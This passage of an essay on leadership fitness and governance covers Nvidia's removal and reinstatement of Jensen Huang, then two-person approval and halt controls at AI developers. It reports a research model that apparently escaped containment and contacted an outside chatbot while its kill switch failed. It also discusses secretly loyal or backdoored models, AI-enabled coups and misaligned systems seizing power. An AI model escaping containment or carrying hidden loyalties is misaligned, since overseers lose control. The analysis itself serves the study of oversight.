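Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive as soon as Huang left. Jones, who had sat on the board since 1993, became its first chair, and the directors began looking for a permanent successor inside and outside the company. Nvidia announced all of these changes together, so everyone knew on the first morning whose instructions to follow. OpenAI's directors had also made this clear in 2023, but their interim leader wanted Sam Altman back, whereas Kress publicly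 committed to running the company without Huang.

On 17 November she presented the quarterly results. Revenue had reached a record $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the next quarter. The results were poor evidence of how the company would do without Huang, because the quarter had ended on 25 October, while he was still in charge. The forecast was somewhat better evidence, though many of the orders behind it had probably also been placed while he was chief executive.

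Kress also said that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments, and guarantees". This was prudent while Congress was investigating the company, but it may have worried the AI companies that rely on Nvidia's money, as well as their shareholders.

Earlier that day Huang had written on X that he would be honoured to return if the board wanted him. Jones answered at the start of the call with analysts, saying that the board had unanimously accepted the resignation and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". He refused to take questions about it. Eight analysts asked questions for about 20 minutes, and none mentioned Huang by name.

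People were less restrained outside the call. A petition called "Stand with Jensen" collected signatures from current and former staff, investors and others in Silicon Valley, according to *Nvidia rejects Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO* (Condon and Chan, 2026). Elon Musk said he had signed it. Like the staff letter at OpenAI, the petition is weak evidence of what most employees thought, because employees who agreed with the board and expected Huang to return had good reason to keep quiet.

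The government was divided. On the day of the resignation, President Trump wrote that only Tim Cook of Apple could replace Huang. That Sunday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who compared Nvidia unfavourably with a regulated bank, called for a clear-out at the company. On Monday, Trump said he "would certainly not mind" if Huang returned.

### What the board relied on when it changed its mind

The board voted unanimously on 23 November to bring Huang back as president, chief executive and director. Nvidia said the directors had met with Huang several times and were satisfied with his candour and his ability to lead. It also said that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident that his return posed no risk to national security.

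The board reinstated the chief executive before the committee of independent directors, assisted by hired lawyers, had finished its investigation, which the board said would continue. The directors may have learned something reassuring between 17 and 23 November, but if so, they didn't publish it. In their announcement, they also didn't mention the code of conduct that Jones had cited to explain the resignation.

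Trump explained the decision to CNBC that day: "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." He said he had spoken to Huang on Sunday and that his administration had assured Nvidia there were no security concerns. He declined to say whether he had called into the board meeting, but added, "Basically, I was represented at the board."

Huang's later testimony supports part of Trump's account, though Trump may have exaggerated, since presidents like to take credit for popular decisions. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. Huang also said Vice-President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to give the board assurances about his return. *Congress Presses Ahead with Nvidia National Security Investigations* (McKenzie, 2026) also says that Trump personally intervened. None of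 this establishes how the directors would have voted if Trump had not intervened.

Trump said Blanche had confirmed that the government "does not possess evidence" of unlawful conduct by Huang. The value of that assurance depends on how thoroughly the government had looked for evidence. Blanche did not say whether federal investigators had interviewed Huang or examined the relationship, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still has security clearance, sources say* (2026).

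Consider an imaginary executive who has a chance *p* of being captured by a foreign state. If he is, investigators have a chance *d* of finding evidence of it. If they never find false evidence, the chance that he is captured after they report finding nothing is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose *p* is 10%. A thorough investigation that would find evidence four times in five reduces the chance to about 2%. A quick look through the files, which would find it one time in ten, reduces it only to about 9%. Both investigators could truthfully say that they had no evidence. (The 10% is there to make the sum work and is not an estimate of anything about Huang.)

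A board should also care about much more than whether there is evidence of a crime. A leader can favour an outside interest without breaking any law, or be vulnerable to pressure that nobody has yet applied.

The source of the assurance was not neutral either. According to Huamani and Madhani, Trump is close to Huang and said the American economy needed him at Nvidia. The administration also decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China. If Trump's account is right, Huang owes his job partly to the government that regulates Nvidia's exports, and he would find it harder to refuse that government a favour. The board would then have accepted the US government's influence to deal with a worry about another government's.

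### What the board created

In the hours before the call on 17 November, the board set up a standing committee that, according to Nvidia, oversees national security, export controls and trade risk. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and the other members are Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. When Nvidia reinstated Huang, it said it was also looking for a chief compliance officer, a new post that will report to the board's nominating and governance committee.

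Jones remained as chair after Huang returned, so someone other than the chief executive leads Nvidia's board. The company also has a compliance officer with direct access to directors and a committee whose job includes asking about China. If all three had been in place a year earlier, an employee worried about Huang or Megaspeed would have had more people to tell. The value of these changes will depend on details Nvidia has not announced, such as whether Huang can dismiss the compliance officer or set her budget.

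The company announced no limits on what Huang may decide while the investigation continues. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) lists the internal controls on him among the open questions. The board could have asked him to stay out of decisions about sales to China and Singapore until the committee reported. This would have cost the company little, because Kress had already said it was no longer shipping its licensed Hopper data-centre chips to China.

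### What the share price shows

| Date | News | Nvidia's shares |
|---|---|---|
| October | | Record high of $239.24 |
| 12 November | Huang's resignation | Down 12% to 14% early on, then about 4% down around midday |
| 17 November | Record results, and the board's refusal to take him back | Up 5.2% after hours |
| 23 November | His reinstatement | Up 33% at the open, to $165.57 |

The first fall in Nvidia's share price was surprisingly brief. Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) reports a 4% loss on 12 November, which is small for the departure of a man who had run the company for 33 years. Reports about him had been circulating for two weeks, so investors may already have allowed for his leaving. The rise on 17 November is weak evidence of how investors viewed the refusal, because the earnings came out at almost the same time and beat expectations.

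The Associated Press figures for 23 November, a 33% rise to $165.57, imply a previous close of about $124.50. Nolan reports a rise of 29% just before trading began and roughly 34% around midday, which supports the percentage. The dollar price is harder to confirm. Nvidia's market value had fallen below $4 trillion on 12 November, which is about $165 a share with roughly 24 billion shares. To close near $124.50 on 20 November, the shares would have had to lose about another quarter of their value in little more than a week, despite record results.

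That is possible, since Nolan describes a sharp sell-off in Nvidia that week. But $124.50 is inferred from a rounded percentage, and a published closing price would be better evidence. If the figure is right, Nvidia's shares had fallen 48% from their October record and were still 31% below it after Huang returned.

Much of that loss had little to do with Huang. AI shares in general had been falling, and Nvidia was already well below its record before he resigned. The effect of his resignation is also hard to separate from the wider decline because Nvidia is so important to the industry. Nolan writes that some investors feared Nvidia's investments and its support for other AI companies could weaken or collapse without him, so doubts about Huang could also have pushed down other companies' shares.

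The usual event-study method has the same problem. On 23 November, the S&P 500 rose 5%. If Nvidia normally moves 1.5 times as much as the market, its expected rise was 7.5%. Subtracting that from Nolan's midday figure leaves an abnormal return of about 26.5%. But news of Huang's return set off the market rally, so subtracting the rally removes part of the effect the method is supposed to measure.

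The remaining 26.5% may also overstate Huang's importance as a manager. Investors learned that day that the president strongly supported Huang while the government was investigating a company that had bought Nvidia's chips. They could reasonably have concluded that harsh penalties or tighter export rules had become less likely. Some of the rise may also have reflected relief that the argument was over.

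With about 24 billion shares, a gain of $41 a share comes to roughly $1 trillion. The directors could not have known the exact sum beforehand, but after the previous week they had strong reason to expect that keeping Huang out would cost the shareholders who elect them a lot of money. The size of the gain does not show whether a foreign intelligence service had influenced him.

The Securities and Exchange Commission has opened a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nolan cites.

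### What Huang told Congress

Huang spent 1 December answering questions from House committees behind closed doors. He said he did not believe that Alice Huang was a spy or that he had ever given her sensitive information, and that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Associated Press' *Huang tells House panels he did not believe woman was a spy* (2026) reports that he also said the government had never given him a "defensive briefing" about her, in which officials warn someone that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them.

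Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was interviewed the day after Huang and contradicted his testimony, according to PBS News' *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Jensen Huang testimony in widening inquiry* (2026). The interviews were private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the two men disagreed about something central or a minor point that one of them had misremembered. Any disagreement is awkward for the directors, who had said nine days earlier that they were satisfied with Huang's candour. If they had waited for their own inquiry, they could have compared the two accounts before voting.

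At a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but maintained that the company had obeyed export controls. Republicans as well as Trump's opponents criticized him. Senator Katie Britt, a Republican, suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety. Senator Pete Ricketts, also a Republican, called for subpoenas to make Nvidia's directors testify. Their testimony could reveal what the government had told them.

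At the hearing, Huang also acknowledged for the first time that he had held a security clearance. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto asked whether he had ever reported his relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen, to the federal government, and he had not. He first said he did not recall filling in the clearance forms, then said he understood he "did not have to disclose Alice in the form" because his lawyers had told him so. Slashdot's *Huang Says He Had Security Clearance But Did Not Report His Affair* (2026) quotes the exchange from *The New York Times*.

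His answer is incomplete because clearance holders must report close and continuing relationships with foreign citizens when they arise, as well as on the application form. Advice about the form would not settle whether he had to report a relationship that began or became closer after he submitted it. The value of the advice also depends on what he had told the lawyers.

On 5 December, reporters and others were still pressing the administration about this. According to *CIA director pressed on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's security clearance, China concerns* (Sinkewicz, 2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe said that people with clearances would have to disclose such ties and that the rule would apply to his own subordinates. His answer is hard to reconcile with the advice Huang described. It is also in some tension with the administration's earlier assurance to the board, though someone can break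 a reporting rule without being a danger to the country.

The high-level clearance reportedly gave Huang access to American nuclear secrets, as Dent writes in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang reportedly had high-level US security clearance* (2026). Oneindia's *Jensen Huang's US Nuclear Secrets Clearance Revoked* (2026) identifies it as Q-level clearance, which the Department of Energy grants.

News organisations have disagreed about what happened to Huang's security clearance. Oneindia reported in its headline that officials had revoked it. After his reinstatement, CBS News first reported that he still held it, and later that it had ended when he resigned and had not been restored by 4 December. The later CBS report is more specific and probably right. Officials revoke a clearance after judging the person who holds it, but they don't need to make any judgement when a clearance ends with a job. If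 the later report is correct, Huang lost his access to secrets without any official ruling on whether he should have reported the relationship.

### How the four steps worked

Nvidia's directors seem to have learned of the problem from news reports, since they said in their statement of 8 November that they were acting "in light of recent reporting". Intelligence officials had known earlier, but they could not dismiss Huang and had not told the directors, who could. The officials may have had a good reason to stay silent, since a warning to Huang could have reached the woman they were watching. The clearance system should have given the government another way to learn about the relationship, but it relied on Huang to report it himself.

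The board's record on judging the problem is mixed. It dealt with the breach of its code in three days, which is impressive for a company that had just publicly expressed confidence in its leader. It hired investigators but never publicly gave its own answer to the question about foreign influence, and instead relied on an administration that wanted Huang back.

Nvidia's board could act easily because Huang had too few votes to resist, the directors were unanimous, and Kress was ready. Jones also gave a brief reason for the resignation. The directors avoided nearly every practical mistake that OpenAI's board had made in 2023, but Huang was still back within two weeks.

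Whether the last step failed depends on why the board reversed itself. Charles Elson, an expert on corporate governance, told Newsweek before the reinstatement that "no one is above company policy, even the CEO". By that principle, a breach serious enough to end Huang's tenure on 11 November was still serious on 23 November. Paul Graham, the co-founder of Y Combinator, took the opposite view, writing that everyone in technology except the board thought it had made "a huge mistake". If Graham was right, the board corrected an error, and a board that couldn't do so would be a danger to sound leaders.

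Remarks by Dan Ives, a financial analyst and longstanding Nvidia enthusiast, show how quickly opinion moved. On 15 November he saw "no chance" of Huang's return as chief executive. Eight days later, after the reinstatement, he said the board had known it "had no choice". In that time the public learned almost nothing new about Huang's conduct, but a great deal about the harm his absence might do and what the president wanted.

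The investigation was about whether a foreign state had gained influence over Huang. Graham argued that Huang was the best person to run Nvidia, which may well be true but has no bearing on that question. If anything, a very able leader would be a more valuable target.

After Huang returned, Nvidia kept its independent chair and its new committee, and the investigation continued. No director is known to have lost a seat over the affair, whereas three of the four who dismissed Altman lost theirs. If the committee's lawyers find something serious, the same directors will have to decide whether to remove Huang a second time, knowing how the market and the president reacted the first time.

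## Dividing authority so that no one person decides alone

Nvidia's directors had to judge one man's fitness twice in two weeks, under pressure from investors and a president. A company can rely less on such judgements by requiring a second person to agree before anyone does something dangerous. If a chief executive needs a colleague's agreement to release a model, the colleague has a chance to stop a terrible decision.

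### Two keys

The two-person rule in American nuclear forces requires at least two authorised people to be present for work on a nuclear weapon, and each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch centre normally has to do the same before a missile can launch.

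A second decision-maker helps most when he doesn't depend on the first. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, whose exhausted captain reportedly ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, also on board, is said to have talked him out of it. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing. But Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, so he didn't owe his post to the captain.

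Adding people to a decision helps much less if they all make the same mistake. In August 2007, US Air Force crews in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing the missiles were unarmed, and flew them to Louisiana. Staff at several stages had skipped checks that would have revealed the warheads. The Air Force took about 36 hours to discover the error.

The two-person rule for U.S. nuclear weapons doesn't apply to the president, and controls at AI developers may have the same gap if they apply to engineers but not the chief executive.

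### What a second approver adds

Suppose one person would wrongly approve 5% of dangerous releases. If a second person with the same error rate must also approve each release, and their mistakes are independent, 0.25% of dangerous releases would get through (0.05 × 0.05).

Reactor engineers use a simple formula to allow for failures with a shared cause. If *p* is each person's chance of failing and β is the share of failures that affect both people at once, the chance that both fail is

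β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

If 30% of failures share a cause, both approvers fail about 1.6% of the time, more than six times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Shared failures account for nearly all of that rate, so adding a third approver with the same weaknesses would reduce it only to 1.5%. A more independent second approver, with only 10% of failures sharing a cause, would reduce it to 0.7%.

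A founder's appointees are seldom independent of him. He probably hired them because he liked their judgement, which often means it resembled his. They read the same test summaries, own shares that rise after a successful launch, and know he can replace them. Suppose the founder alone would approve 5% of dangerous releases, and his head of safety goes along with half of those approvals. Together they would approve 2.5%, so requiring her signature would only halve the risk.

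Requiring a second signature also blocks more good decisions. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of safe releases, again independently, at least one of the two will refuse 9.75% of them. A company can usually correct a wrongful refusal by running another test and asking again, but it can't recall published weights. That difference justifies some extra refusals, although a delay might matter a lot if the release would fix a dangerous flaw in a model already in use.

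Requiring any two of three approvers is a reasonable compromise. If their errors were independent, the group would approve about 0.7% of dangerous releases and refuse about 0.7% of safe ones. It could also act when one member was in hospital. But if 30% of failures affected all three people together, the group would approve about 1.9% of dangerous releases.

Stopping something needs the opposite rule, which lets any one person act alone. If two engineers watch a training run and either can halt it, a dangerous run continues only if both miss the danger. This rule also causes more false alarms. If 200 employees could halt a run and each did so wrongly once every ten years, the company would face about 20 unnecessary halts a year. That is probably tolerable if each lasts an hour, but not if each lasts a week.

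### Approval and halt controls at AI developers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes different safeguards for research, use by staff and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The move from research to staff use is important because the model then gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.

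OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the Foundation's safety committee oversees them. But under the 2025 rules, the advisory group only advises the chief executive.

Rules on access to weights look more like the nuclear rule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "multi-party approval" among the protections for unreleased weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced two-party authorisation for access to weights. These controls make it much harder for a thief or angry engineer acting alone to copy a model. They would offer less protection against a chief executive who told two loyal employees to approve his request.

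OpenAI has also promised to show the Foundation's committee any material changes to its governance framework and publish the reasons within 30 days. A chief executive who openly weakened the approval rule would therefore attract some attention.

OpenAI learned in September 2026 that detecting a problem doesn't guarantee stopping it quickly. A research model found a gap in the system meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026).

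OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job needs permission every time it asks the model for more output, and the system refuses if someone has marked the job for termination. Automated monitors can also pause a job on their own, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). If Control Room breaks or someone switches it off, the model's output also stops.

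Letting an engineer halt a run is a good safeguard against a runaway model, but when the danger is an unfit leader, it matters just as much who can restart the run. If an engineer can halt a run in 35 seconds but the chief executive can resume it a minute later, the engineer can object but cannot keep the run stopped. A better rule would allow a run to resume after a serious safety halt only with approval from someone the chief executive cannot dismiss.

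A leader can also weaken controls through the budget. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. A chief executive short of computing power could cut the monitoring without formally overruling anyone.

| Control | Who has to agree | Can the chief executive overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased weights at OpenAI | More than one authorised person | Possibly, by directing the people who approve |
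| Release at OpenAI, under the 2025 rules | The advisory group recommends and the chief executive decides | Yes, though the board can reverse him and the Foundation's committee can halt a release |
| Halting a research run at OpenAI | An automated monitor or a person | Possibly; no rule against his ordering a restart is publicly known |
| Access to weights at Anthropic | Two authorised people | Possibly, by directing the people who approve |
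| Finding a model below a danger threshold at Anthropic, under its 2025 policy | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Not alone on paper, but the officer works for him |
| Release of a model past a danger threshold at Google DeepMind, under its 2025 framework | An internal governance body | Unclear |

Checks on special-purpose models are weaker. OpenAI limits some of its models' strongest abilities to vetted users through Daybreak, a programme for cyber defence, and Rosalind, a life-sciences model. Vetting customers may keep out attackers, but it doesn't restrict what executives build for themselves. Developers also make versions of models without the usual refusals so that researchers can test how dangerous the models are. No developer is publicly known to require approval from someone outside management before such a version is trained or used.

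### When a leader no longer needs people

These controls assume that a leader needs other people's help. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove that need. It notes that even dictators now rely on others to keep power. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse orders, and engineers at an AI developer can refuse to work, leak a plan or resign. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, most employees threatened to resign, which helped bring him back as CEO.

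*AI-enabled coups*, from the research group Forethought, where Davidson works, concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. It identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup with such AI, and describes three ways the AI would help them.

A leader could replace staff with AI workers that obeyed only him. He could also have models trained with a secret loyalty that ordinary tests didn't reveal. If those models helped build their successors, or if an army bought them, the loyalty could spread to systems he had never controlled. Or he could keep the strongest model for a small group, which would have better plans and cyberweapons than anyone trying to stop it.

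Today, a chief executive who wanted to hide a secret loyalty in next year's model would probably need help from people who prepare training data, run the training and test the result, and any of them might tell the board. If AI agents did most of that work and one other person checked it, he would need to deceive or recruit only that person. OpenAI has already had 10,000 agents work together on one mathematics problem, according to 日本時事新聞, though that doesn't show that agents could run a company.

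Davidson and his co-authors want developers to include rules against assisting coups in the documents that set out how models should behave, and to have several independent groups test whether the models comply. They also recommend checking models, training data and training code for secret loyalties, and securing models even against senior executives. They want developers to share strong capabilities with several independent bodies so that no small group has exclusive access. They want governments to require these measures, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and ensure that no single person directs enough military AI to seize power.

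Sharing capabilities may be the hardest of these proposals to carry out safely. A model that could help overthrow a government could presumably help terrorists too, so each additional group with access adds some risk. Giving access to a legislature's technical staff or a rival agency would be safer than publishing the weights, but it would still require trusting those people.

Another objection is that a coup would be harder than the argument implies. Rival developers and foreign governments would have strong models too, and a leader would need chips, electricity and buildings that other people control. These obstacles make a national takeover less likely, but they offer less protection against a leader who only wants to escape the board's oversight.

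Someone plotting a coup with AI would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because he couldn't easily use people to control them. This risk might deter a sensible leader but might not deter an erratic one, which is a reason to worry about fitness and loyal AI workers together.

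### What Anthropic tells Claude to do about Anthropic

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and used to train its general-access Claude models, includes a rule of the kind Davidson and his co-authors want. Claude should refuse to help people grab power, as a conscientious soldier or employee might, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". Anthropic explains that people who grabbed power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and that replacing those helpers with AI might remove an important check.

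To decide whether someone is seeking power legitimately, Claude should consider whether they use fair methods such as winning elections or building better products, whether courts, voters or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they act openly. Helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control of society, the military or the economy is one of a few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for it.

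If Anthropic's own official processes engage in extreme misconduct, the company wants Claude to withdraw its help and become passive. Claude should not lie, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being retrained or shut down. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without permission, because it thinks Claude's judgement is not yet good enough for that.

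If Claude suspects that a chief executive's order is part of a plot, it is supposed only to refuse. This is a cautious compromise, and probably the right one while models make as many mistakes as they do, because a model that sabotaged its developer whenever it suspected a plot would be dangerous if it was wrong. But a human approver who refused the order could also warn the board. Unless somebody reads the record of Claude's refusal, the chief executive can try a different model.

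He could also change the model. Claude should not resist retraining, so the rule lasts only as long as the people who control training want it to. The constitution also doesn't fully apply to Anthropic's specialised models. Anthropic writes that it has internal mechanisms to stop its official channels from misusing Claude and that it aims to strengthen them. Requiring joint approval would help most as part of those mechanisms.

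The evidence on whether models would comply is mostly indirect. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues asked people and language models to carry out tasks for someone else, sometimes with instructions to cheat. The models followed fully dishonest instructions more often than people did. Explicit warnings reduced the cheating but usually didn't end it. The tasks involved small sums and older models, so the results are a poor guide to what Claude would do in a coup, but they don't support the idea that AI workers naturally substitute for human conscience.

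There is stronger evidence that a developer can remove a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A company's own leaders would have far better access to the model than these outside researchers had.

Auditors may be able to find a hidden loyalty with enough access. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. A real hidden loyalty could be harder to find, because the aim in this test was much simpler than loyalty to a person and nobody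 was trying to obstruct the auditors.

### Who could raise an alarm

California's SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and can go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. According to TensorFeed, the law's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

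The law requires a large developer to give its directors and officers the internal reports at least quarterly, but the company may withhold a report from any director or officer accused in it of wrongdoing. A complaint about the chief executive can therefore reach the board without going through him, which avoids a problem that makes many reporting systems fail.

SB 53's protections apply only to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out some people who might notice that a leader is unfit. A safety researcher who sees her chief executive approve a release without reading the results of a failed test would have a good claim to protection if the danger was large enough. The chief executive's assistant, who knows he has been drunk at work for days, probably would not.

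Other laws fill some of these gaps. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report conduct they reasonably believe is illegal, and federal law protects staff of listed companies who report securities fraud. From August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules also cover breaches of its AI Act. Most of these laws require a suspected offence, so they don't protect someone who reports only bad judgement. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would cover reports of substantial and specific dangers from AI even where no law had been broken.

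Employees with legal protection may also need assurance that they won't lose money by speaking out. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements. Under the company's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, any employee can report a possible violation of the safety rules. Employees can also request a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, so they can at least find out when a leader has ignored the group's advice.

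People from outside the company have less to lose than employees by speaking up. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto publication. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. These include rules for talking to employees, resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

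OpenAI's assessors are meant to evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced that its assessors will judge its leaders. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners fails on this point, because American examiners formally rate the quality of every bank's management.

Assessors could review a leader's decisions without examining his health or character. Each quarter they could report how often he overruled a safety recommendation, what reasons he gave and whether those reasons matched the evidence available at the time. They should send the report to the board, or to the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, before the chief executive sees it. Limiting the report to decisions about training, release and halts would answer much of his likely complaint that the assessors were second-guessing business decisions.

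### Deputies and sudden absence

Joint approval can create a new problem if one of the approvers is unavailable. A developer that needs two signatures to stop a dangerous run is worse off than one that needs none, so stopping a run should never depend on reaching a particular person.

McDonald's handled a sudden vacancy in its top job well in 2004, but one named successor would not have been enough. In April, its chief executive, Jim Cantalupo, died of a suspected heart attack at a company convention, and the board appointed Charlie Bell, the chief operating officer, the same day. Doctors soon found that Bell had cancer. He resigned that November, and the board appointed Jim Skinner.

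The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to adopt succession guidelines that cover emergencies. Nasdaq, where SpaceX is listed, has no equivalent requirement. A general plan to find a new chief executive would also be too slow for an AI developer, which needs to know within minutes who can make decisions about a training run.

The board of such a company could approve an ordered list of at least three deputies and give each of them the necessary passwords, contacts and safety briefings. The board should choose the deputies itself instead of leaving that to the chief executive. A deputy taking over without warning could halt a training run immediately but would need a second approver to restart it or to release a model. The company should rehearse the handover while the chief executive is healthy and reachable, perhaps during his holiday. If he repeatedly calls in to overrule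 the deputy, the board will know that he may not give up control in a real handover.
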